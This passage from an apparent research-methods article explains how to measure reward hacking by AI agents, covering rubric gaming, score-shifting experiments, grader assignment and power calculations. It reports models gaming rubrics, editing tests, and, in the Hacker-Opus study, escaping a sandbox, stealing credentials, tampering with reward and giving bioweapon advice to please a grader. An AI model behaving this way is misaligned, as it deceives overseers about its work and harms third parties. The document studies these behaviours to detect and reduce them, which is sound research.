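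They then tried to reduce the hacking by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model could not rely on the same criteria every time. With about half the criteria removed, the average reference score late in training was 7.0 points higher on science and 2.0 points higher on medicine.

The medical result is within the variation between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same medical setup and half the rubric's criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2, about 3 points above the 23.2 of the model trained on the full rubric, but the other averaged 23.1. The larger science result comes from one run of each kind.

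### Higher coverage and less appropriate advice

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then used one judge to score its HealthBench answers on two measures, which avoids the problem of two judges having different biases. *Coverage* is how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its question. *Appropriateness* is how well it meets separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether it clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. Training used neither the physicians' criteria nor this judge.

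Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three training seeds, and the pattern held in each. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

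Using the same judge for both measures doesn't make them equally accurate, since the judge may be biased on one set of criteria and not the other. Two judges that saw no rubric gave some independent support, preferring the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. But they disagreed in science, preferring the untrained model in 1% and 90% of comparisons, and in writing both strongly preferred the trained model.

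The researchers blame the way the training score combines criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the points with several easy ones. To test this, they kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the judge's verdicts became a score:

| Training score | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
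| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the whole list at once recovered slightly more. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of it. So how a rubric combines its criteria affects how much damage training does, even when the criteria stay the same.

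It doesn't account for most of the damage. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to their grouped scores still adding up points from different groups. Yet when they merged all the groups into one, leaving nothing to add, appropriateness reached only 36.9. This somewhat supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics themselves are incomplete, although training with a single group also gave the model less to learn from, because most of its answers to a question received identical scores.

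### Editing an answer and grading it again

None of these training runs isolates claim (d), the effect of a single hack on the score. A direct test is to grade an answer, add the hack and grade it again. The task and the rest of the answer stay the same, so task difficulty and the model's ability can't confound the comparison.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in score, in points, for two ways of combining the same criteria.

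| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups that must all be met |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Rephrasing an answer changes nothing important, so it serves as the baseline. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score about 6 points more than rephrasing did. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by less than 1 point, so replacing that advice with an empty mention of an item would probably raise the score.

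The gain depends on the subject as well as the scoring rule. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much as adding relevant and correct material that was not in the rubric, but in science and writing, naming an item earned no detectable credit. The science criteria require things such as a derivation, which an answer can't supply by mentioning a term. In 195 of 300 science cases, naming an item did not change the score.

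In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared whole answers instead of edits. They gave AI models questions that the supplied evidence could not answer and asked them to write rubrics. An attacking model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, whether or not it was honest.

In one case, the answer had to be a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contained no such figure, and according to it, nobody had run a trial on preventing infection. The rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of 0.0%. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 points, while an honest answer that no estimate was possible scored 36.

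The two answers differ throughout, so this 64-point difference isn't the effect of one false claim. An honest answer could not earn the 30 points that the rubric reserved for giving a percentage and not hedging. The fault lay in the rubric, which the grader applied as written.

The case is also a single example, and most attacks failed. Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacking answer makes claims that the evidence rules out and scores at least as high as the honest one. By this definition, rubrics from eleven models were exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. On 45 questions chosen for being easy to exploit, rubrics that stated what the evidence supported were never exploited.

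These rates depend on which AI checker decides whether an attacking answer violates the evidence. For one model's rubrics on the 45 questions, the researchers kept the answers and scores the same but changed the checker. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with one checker, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third.

### From these effects to the raw correlation

CHERRL provides the clearest evidence that pressure can increase hacking, because the researchers chose the hack and could count it directly. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with a weak grader increased undeserved credit, though some of that credit may be ordinary error. Gao and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout* and the training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how pressure affects a second score, which is indirect evidence about hacking. The edited answers show how much a particular hack raises the score.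 The attacks in *ImpossibleRubrics* show that dishonest answers can outscore honest ones, but not how much hacking raises scores on average.

Even if optimising a model against a grader increases reward hacking, we can't infer that its higher-scoring outputs contain more hacking than its lower-scoring ones. The outputs being compared often come from one version of the model, so they all follow the same amount of training. Suppose the share of answers containing self-praise rises from 2% to 100% during training. Every answer from the final model then contains the hack, so there are no answers without it to compare scores against.

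The gain from a hack doesn't predict the correlation either, because hacks may be concentrated in poor work. If an empty mention adds 7.3 points, but models use it mainly in answers that would otherwise score 10 points below average, those answers still end up 2.7 points below average. This happened early in CHERRL's self-praise runs, where successful answers were less likely than unsuccessful ones to contain self-praise, although it always earned a bonus and the models eventually learned to use it.

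## How to design a test

The five claims about scores and hacking need different comparisons, so researchers should first define the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate. This means choosing which work to compare, what counts as a hack, and whether to measure an association or an effect.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Across outputs | Hack rate in high-scoring work minus hack rate in low-scoring work | A random sample of all outputs, with no adjustment |
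| (b) Within a task | The same difference, averaged over tasks | Many runs per task by the same model |
| (c) Across models | Change in hack rate as models' average scores rise | Many models from many developers, with the same tasks and agent software |
| (d) Effect of a hack | Score with the hack minus score without it | Add a hack to finished work and regrade it, or open and close a shortcut at random |
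| (e) Effect of pressure | Hack rate under strong pressure minus hack rate under weak pressure | Random assignment to different amounts of training, attempts or score feedback |

The estimand also determines what to adjust for. A company that wants to know how far it can trust its own top-scoring work is asking about (a) and should not adjust for difficulty, because the mix of tasks partly determines how trustworthy that work is. An adjusted comparison would answer (b).

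Testing claims (a) to (c) requires representative samples and accurate labels. The most reliable way to test the causal claims, (d) and (e), is a randomized experiment.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose researchers have 170 programming tasks and run one agent eight times on each, for a total of 1,360 runs. The agent can submit its work several times per run. On each task, the researchers randomly assign two runs to each combination of two conditions:

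- **Score shown or hidden.** The agent sees its proxy score after each submission, or only a message that the submission has arrived.
- **Shortcut open or closed.** The agent can edit the tests that produce its score, or the test file is read-only and software blocks any change. The software records every attempt to change the tests in both cases.

This is called a *factorial experiment* because it varies two factors in every combination. Here are some made-up results:

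| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut closed: runs with an attempted hack | 4% | 8% |
| Shortcut open: runs with an attempted hack | 10% | 22% |
| Shortcut closed: average proxy score | 50 | 55 |
| Shortcut open: average proxy score | 53 | 63 |

Showing the score raises the rate of attempted hacks by 4 percentage points when the shortcut is closed and 12 when it is open. The average of these, 8 points, is the *main effect* of feedback. It shows whether seeing a score leads agents to hack, which is one form of claim (e). It doesn't show whether training has the same effect, or whether the effect comes from low scores in particular.

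Opening the shortcut raises the hacking rate by 6 points when the score is hidden and by 14 when it is shown. The average of the two, 10 points, is the main effect, which measures how much hacking depends on an easy opportunity.

The *interaction* is the difference between the two feedback effects, 12 − 4 = 8 points. A positive interaction means that feedback increases hacking more when there is a weakness to exploit. If the interaction were zero, feedback would prompt as many extra hacking attempts when the tests were protected as when they were exploitable.

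The scores also test claim (d). When agents see their scores, opening the shortcut raises the average score by 8 points. If agents hack successfully in 20% of those runs, and the open shortcut affects scores only in the hacked runs, each successful hack adds an average of 8 / 0.20 = 40 points. This calculation avoids comparing hacked runs with honest ones, which might differ in other ways. But it would be wrong if, for example, agents in the closed condition wasted time trying to get around the protection.

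Every final submission also needs a reference score. If making the shortcut available raises the proxy score but lowers the reference score, agents are probably hacking instead of doing honest work.

A regression can estimate all these effects together:

Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + β₁Fᵢⱼ + β₂Oᵢⱼ + β₃FᵢⱼOᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Y is the outcome of run j on task i, such as 1 if the agent attempts a hack and 0 if it doesn't. F is 1 if the agent sees its score, O is 1 if the shortcut is open, and ε is the remaining variation. The task effect αᵢ accounts for stable differences between tasks, as in the earlier fixed-effects analysis.

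With this coding, β₁ is the effect of feedback when the shortcut is closed (4 points), β₂ is the effect of the shortcut when the score is hidden (6 points), and β₃ is the interaction (8 points). If the researchers code both factors as −½ and +½ instead, β₁ and β₂ become the main effects, which are 8 and 10 points.

Researchers can use the same runs to test claim (b) by comparing the scores of hacked and honest runs on the same task and in the same condition. They can only use tasks with both kinds of run, so they will usually need more than two runs per condition. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent often hacked in some runs but not in others with the same structure, so such comparisons are possible.

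### Setting up the runs

All the conditions should run during the same period and on the same computers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared runs in which tests from earlier requests were visible with runs in which they were hidden. One model had a network problem during its visible-test runs, and another used different server setups for its visible-test and hidden-test runs, so the differences in these models' overall results couldn't be attributed to test visibility.

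The agent also needs to know that the shortcut is off limits, or using it may not be a hack. An explicit ban makes this clear but also reduces hacking. Phan and colleagues prefer to convey the rule through the situation, such as a job interview, because a ban suggests to the agent that someone is checking for cheating. Either way, researchers should use the same wording in every condition.

A short pilot can show whether the tasks are suitable. A task that an agent always hacks or never hacks, regardless of the condition, adds little to an experiment on hack rates. In one of the Wordle experiments by Roth, Samanta and colleagues, two of the five models never hacked, so they had to be left out of the analysis of repeated hacking.

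*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar structure. The agents controlled simulated optical instruments, for example by choosing which patterns of light to project onto an object to measure its shape. Some agents received only a performance score, while others also received measurements of specific physical faults, such as light falling outside the intended area. The researchers also varied the instructions, asking the agent either to choose the next valid step or to prioritize an immediate rise in the score. They calculated the true physical performance separately and never showed it to the agents.

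With the score alone, 23.6% to 39.0% of decisions, depending on the task, raised the score without a physical improvement. With the fault measurements, 0.9% to 1.9% did.

All the agents saw the score, so this comparison measures the effect of better feedback, not the effect of showing a score. A decision that raises the score without improving the experiment can also be an honest mistake. The study can therefore help design a feedback experiment but can't replace one.

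In a separate comparison, *OPERA* gave some agents numbers that resembled the fault measurements in quantity, timing and distribution but were unrelated to the current state of the experiment. A feedback experiment could include a similar control to check whether agents respond to the information in the score or just to seeing an extra number.

Researchers can also vary the instructions to increase pressure. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), a study of data-science agents, telling agents to maximise the reward raised it by only 0.003 when the scoring criteria were hidden and 0.014 when they were disclosed. Quality on hidden tests fell by 0.050 and 0.039, respectively. Without the hidden tests, the researchers would have seen only the small rise in reward.

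### Changing the score that an agent sees

If showing scores increases hacking, low scores may be the reason, but scores also give agents information about the grader. A sharper test of reverse causation changes the score itself. After an agent's first submission, software calculates the real proxy score, S₁, and adds a random amount, Z. The agent sees the total:

D = S₁ + Z

Suppose Z is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, whatever the quality of the work. The researchers show the agent the displayed score, D, and record whether it then attempts a hack. Because Z is random, any systematic difference in later hacking between the three groups comes from the displayed score.

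For example, suppose 30% of agents hack when the displayed score is shifted by −10 and 20% hack when it is shifted by +10. Lowering the displayed score by 20 points then raises the hack rate by 10 percentage points, or half a percentage point per point of score. If honest work scores 40 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the effect stays proportional over that range, the lower scores alone would make the hack rate 20 percentage points higher on hard tasks.

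Some agents will stop as soon as they see a high score. The analysis should keep these agents and count their runs as having no later hack. Dropping them would remove mostly agents with a positive shift, so the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

Researchers can make this test more precise by copying each run, including the conversation and all the files, just after the first submission and giving each copy a different shift. The copies have the same history, so earlier differences between agents can't explain differences in what the copies do next. Arcadia Impact similarly copied its agents' conversations to question the agents about their aims.

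#### Will the agent believe it?

An agent that has just watched all its tests pass will probably not believe a score of 40%. The displayed score should therefore come from something the agent can't check, such as hidden tests or an AI judge, and experimenters should shift it by no more than the grader's ordinary errors.

If an AI judge's scores for the same submission vary, researchers may not need false scores. They can have the judge grade the submission several times and show each copy of the agent one of the scores at random. If the scores are 61, 66, 70 and 75, one copy might see 61 and another 75, and both scores would be genuine.

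Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warn that models can be suspicious of claims placed in their instructions or other input. They change a model's beliefs through training instead. They train two copies of the same model on invented articles, textbooks and papers. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write repeated operations in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

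grader gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If one copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of cases and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The test gives the grader and the developer opposite preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

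Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to reward hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap also tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training.

This method doesn't depend on the model believing a message, but researchers must train a new model for each belief. It also measures how a model responds to a grader's preferences, not to a disappointing score. Researchers could adapt it by teaching one copy of the model that a grader is strict and the other that it is lenient.

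#### Carry-over and impossible tasks

In the Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. An agent that saw both high and low scores in the same run could therefore carry a habit, or knowledge of a shortcut, from one condition to the other. The simplest solution is to start each run with an empty memory and record only whether the agent hacks after the first shifted score. If researchers shift later scores as well, they should choose each shift at random and use g-methods to separate the effects of successive scores.

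Agents must also work separately. If they share a leaderboard, a score shown to one agent can affect the others, so researchers should assign whole groups of agents to a condition and treat each group as one unit.

A low score differs from an impossible task because the agent may still be able to improve its work honestly. In a score-shifting experiment, the tasks should be solvable, and the shift should stay the same for the whole run so that an honest improvement of five points raises the displayed score by five points. If the score stayed low whatever the agent did, the task would in effect be impossible. Phan and colleagues avoid obvious contradictions because an agent that notices one may think the task is broken and try to repair it.

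To compare the two situations, researchers can randomly assign agents sound or contradictory tests for the same task and shift the score separately. *Breaking Bad* varied the reported number of failures, but in that test it measured the model's activations, not whether the model went on to hack.

### Strict and lenient graders

Researchers can also vary the score by randomly assigning agents to strict or lenient graders. Economists have used the same idea to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. The assignment serves as an *instrument*, a source of random variation in the score an agent sees that lets researchers estimate the score's effect on later hacking.

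Suppose the lenient grader scores first submissions 12 points higher on average than the strict one. After seeing these scores, 24% of the agents with the lenient grader hack, compared with 30% of those with the strict grader. The estimated effect of one extra point is

(24 − 30) / 12 = −0.5 percentage points

Four assumptions are necessary:

- **Random assignment.** Nothing about the agent or its work influences which grader it gets.
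- **Relevance.** The graders differ enough in the scores they give. If the gap were only one point, a small chance difference in hack rates would produce a huge estimate.
- **Exclusion.** The choice of grader affects later hacking only through the score that the agent sees.
- **Monotonicity.** The lenient grader never gives a piece of work a lower score than the strict one would. Otherwise, the assignment would raise some agents' scores and lower others', and the estimate would be hard to interpret.

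Exclusion, the requirement that the grader affect hacking only through the score, is the easiest condition to violate. A strict grader may write harsher comments or reveal more about its criteria. A lenient grader may be easier to fool, and an agent that notices this has more reason to hack. To avoid these problems, the agent should see only a number for its first submission, and a single grader should score all later work. The lenient grader should give honest work higher scores without being easier to fool.

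To check monotonicity, researchers can have both graders score every first submission, show the agent only its assigned grader's score, and count how often the lenient grader gives the lower score.

The biased judges that Wang and colleagues built in CHERRL do not work as this kind of instrument because they give a bonus for a feature such as self-praise, which changes the reward for hacking as well as the score. They are better suited to claim (e), which concerns how a rewarded hack spreads during training.

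Randomly shifting scores has an advantage over using different graders because only the number changes. Using different graders is more useful when researchers can't show false scores or when a company already assigns work to graders at random. With existing data, researchers can estimate each grader's leniency from its scores for other agents' work, since including the work under study would mix that work's quality into the estimate.

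### Hiding the grader as well as the score

An agent that never sees its score may still know that a test suite or judge will evaluate its work. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, suggests that this knowledge could matter a great deal. The researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model comparable to Claude Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments that they knew could be hacked. They consider it a plausible example of what training might produce if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect hacking.

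In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to please the grader or get a high score. The version it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

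Hacker-Opus appeared to behave well in evaluations that lacked a clear grader or a high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. They caution that it would be very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

The contrast between these evaluations doesn't isolate the effect of noticing a grader, because they also differ in what the model could gain by misbehaving. A cleaner test would give agents the same task and the same shortcut under three conditions:

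1. Nothing mentions grading.
2. The instructions mention a grader, but the agent never sees a score.
3. The agent sees its score after each submission.

The researchers would score the work in all three conditions. The difference between conditions 1 and 2 is the effect of mentioning a grader, and the difference between 2 and 3 is the effect of feedback.

Removing every sign of a grader may be difficult. Højmark and colleagues describe asking a model for a random odd number when apparently stray text showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model noticed the text and answered 4. File names and test folders could also reveal a grader, and a model may assume it is being graded even without such clues.

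A model that hacks often in training or on benchmarks might rarely hack in everyday work with no visible grader. Researchers should therefore choose tasks in which the grader is about as noticeable as in the work they want to understand.

### When nothing can be randomised

Researchers often have only records of work that agents have already done. In that case, the best observational study starts with every attempt, including runs that failed or that the agent abandoned. Each run needs the kind of timestamped record described earlier. If researchers can't label every run, they should label a random sample from each range of scores and weight the results to match the full collection.

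The main comparison should be between runs of the same task by the same model version, with the same software and instructions. *GRACE-DS* used this approach for a related question, whether agents' rewards matched the quality of their work. It calculated a separate correlation for each of ten tasks, with 336 runs per task. Researchers could calculate the correlation between score and hacking the same way, then average it across tasks.

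Many collections have only one or two runs per task, so researchers need a measure of difficulty to compare similar tasks. This measure should come from other runs. For example, *SimHack* (2026), a study that tries to predict hacking before training begins, sampled 256 or 1,024 solutions to each programming problem from the untrained model and calculated how often they were correct and how often they were hacks. With 256 samples, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

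The runs used to measure difficulty should ideally have no access to the shortcut, so that hacks don't distort the measurement. They should also be entirely separate from the runs being compared. If researchers instead measure difficulty for each run by averaging the task's other scores, a high-scoring run will seem to come from a harder task than a low-scoring run of the same task, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest. Researchers can also measure difficulty from the task itself before the agents act, as Xu and colleagues did in *OPERA*.

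#### Labelling hacks without seeing the score

For the reason given earlier, the people or AI judges who label hacks should not see either score or whether the run passed. Researchers also need to remove scores that appear elsewhere in the record, such as in an agent's remark that it has reached 95%.

Hiding the score from a monitor may reduce its accuracy only slightly, if at all. Wang and colleagues asked AI monitors to find the point at which hacking began in six training runs. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected hacking in three of the six, and so did a version that also saw the scores. In the runs where they detected hacking, their estimates of when it began were off by a total of 217 training steps without the scores and 300 with them. Seeing the scores did not improve the monitor's results here, though three runs are too few to show that it made them worse.

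A blind judge can still mislabel runs. *Incident-Arena* compared AI judges' labels for the same runs and found that Claude Opus 5 agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.63) but with GPT-6 Astra on only 44.4% (kappa 0.12). Using one judge for high-scoring runs and another for low-scoring runs could therefore create a large false difference between the two groups. The same judge or panel should label every run, and people should check a random sample at each score level to estimate how labeling errors vary with the score.

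#### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Within-task comparisons can't remove differences between runs of the same task. For example, an agent may happen to open a file early on that both helps with honest work and reveals a shortcut. A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong such an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. If the factor changes the hack rate by the same amount in high-scoring and low-scoring runs, the distortion is

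difference in how common the factor is × its effect on the hack rate

Suppose hacks are 4 percentage points more common in high-scoring runs. A factor that is 40 percentage points more common in those runs and raises the hack rate by 10 points would explain the whole difference, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. A factor that is only 10 points more common would have to raise the hack rate by 40 points. Researchers can judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing these figures with the same figures for factors they have measured, such as run length.

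Researchers should also check whether the result depends on their choices in the analysis. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 25 combinations of thresholds for a score increase and a physical improvement, and the difference between the types of feedback remained. *GRACE-DS* recalculated its rewards for the same 3,360 runs with different weights. These checks are useful, but they can't reveal an unmeasured confounder.

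### Variables that should not be held constant

Adjusting for the quality of the final work can make high scores go with more hacking credit, even if high-scoring work contains less hacking overall. In the equation S = Q + E + noise, the score is the sum of quality, hacking credit and noise. Among outputs of equal quality, scores differ only because of hacking credit and noise, so higher scores will go with more hacking credit unless noise cancels the relation.

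Adjusting for quality can make sense for claim (d), but only for quality that hacking hasn't affected. Suppose a hack adds 30 points to the score but also leads the agent to stop working early, which lowers quality by 10 points. The hack then raises the score by 20 points in total. Adjusting for final quality would give 30, because it removes the effect of stopping early. A test could instead adjust for the agent's reference score just before the hack.

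Adjusting for final success causes the selection problem described earlier, in which agents that can't solve the task appear among the passing runs only if they hacked. Random assignment doesn't prevent this. If feedback helps some agents pass honestly and others pass by hacking, the passing runs in the two conditions will contain different mixes of agents, even though the full groups were comparable.

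The same can happen with a less obvious restriction. Prasad and colleagues tested whether asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment reduced hacking. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hack rate was 55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it. If the request changed which agents logged an experiment, these groups may not be comparable. Including all assigned runs would avoid the problem.

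Researchers can usually adjust safely for a variable measured before the assignment, such as difficulty estimated from earlier runs. They need a causal reason to adjust for anything measured later, and the diagram of causes and effects can help them decide.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in the hack rate from 10% to 15%. They want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level if the rise is real. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

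n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hack rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per condition.

Small studies can easily miss a difference of this size. Prasad and colleagues' test of reflection compared 63 runs with 71 and found nearly equal rates, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference spans about −16 to +18 percentage points, even assuming every run was independent. The result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

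Detecting a smaller effect takes far more runs, about 2,500 per condition for a rise from 10% to 12.5%. Detector error also increases the number of runs required. The imperfect detector in the earlier example shrank a difference of 5 percentage points to 3.75, which takes about 1,370 runs per condition to detect.

#### Several runs on the same task

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The *intra-task correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if one run's outcome doesn't help predict another's on the same task, and 1 if all runs on a task have the same outcome.

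If researchers assign whole tasks to one condition or the other, with m runs per task, they must multiply the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same task, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 680 to about 1,900 per condition, or about 190 tasks. If one condition happens to get more of the easily hacked tasks, this can create a difference between the conditions that extra runs on the same tasks don't remove.

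*OPERA* collected 7,486 valid decisions from only 90 independent problems, about 83 per problem. If decisions on the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would estimate the overall rate only as precisely as about 430 independent decisions. Xu and colleagues therefore treated the problem, not the decision, as the unit of analysis.

Randomising within tasks avoids most of this problem because every task appears in both conditions. A task that leads to frequent hacking raises the hack rate in both, so its effect cancels out when the two are compared. If the treatment has the same effect on every task, this design multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. A ρ of 0.2 reduces 680 runs per condition to about 550.

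Variation between tasks still matters because the treatment may work better on some tasks than on others. Suppose its effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 10 runs per task, five in each condition, researchers who want to generalise to other tasks now need about 700 runs per condition, still far fewer than 1,900.

The factorial experiment with 170 tasks has 680 runs with the score shown and 680 with it hidden. It would have about 80% power to detect an average rise from 10% to 15%, even with that much variation. The same 1,360 runs also test the main effect of opening the shortcut. Detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points would take about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the interaction estimate has twice the standard error.

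### Reading the results

The raw link, the within-task link and the feedback effect measure different things, so researchers should interpret them together. In the table below, a feedback effect means that agents shown randomly lowered scores hack more often afterwards. Claim (d), that hacks raise scores, needs separate evidence, which researchers can get by opening the shortcut or regrading edited work.

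| Raw link | Within-task link | Feedback effect | What the pattern supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or inverse | Positive | Present | Differences between tasks hide a link, and low scores prompt hacking | Runs that go well may also find more shortcuts. The results don't show how much low scores contribute to the weak raw link. |
| None or inverse | Positive | Absent | Differences between tasks hide a link that does not depend on low displayed scores | Agents may not have believed the scores, or may judge their progress in other ways. Runs that go well may also find more shortcuts. |
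| None or inverse | None or inverse | Present | Low scores prompt hacking, which may offset what successful hacks add to scores | Many hacks may fail or incur a penalty, or the detector may miss the successful ones. |
| None or inverse | None or inverse | Absent | No evidence of a link on these tasks | There may be too few runs, too many scores at the maximum, or missed hacks. Hacks may also raise scores but occur mainly in poor work. |
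| Positive | Positive | Present or absent | High-scoring work contains more hacks, both overall and within tasks | The labels may depend on the score. The link alone doesn't show that hacks raised the scores. |
| Positive | None or inverse | Present or absent | Differences between tasks, models or stages of training produce the raw link | Tasks with easy shortcuts may have high scores in all runs. Too few tasks may have both hacked and honest runs. |
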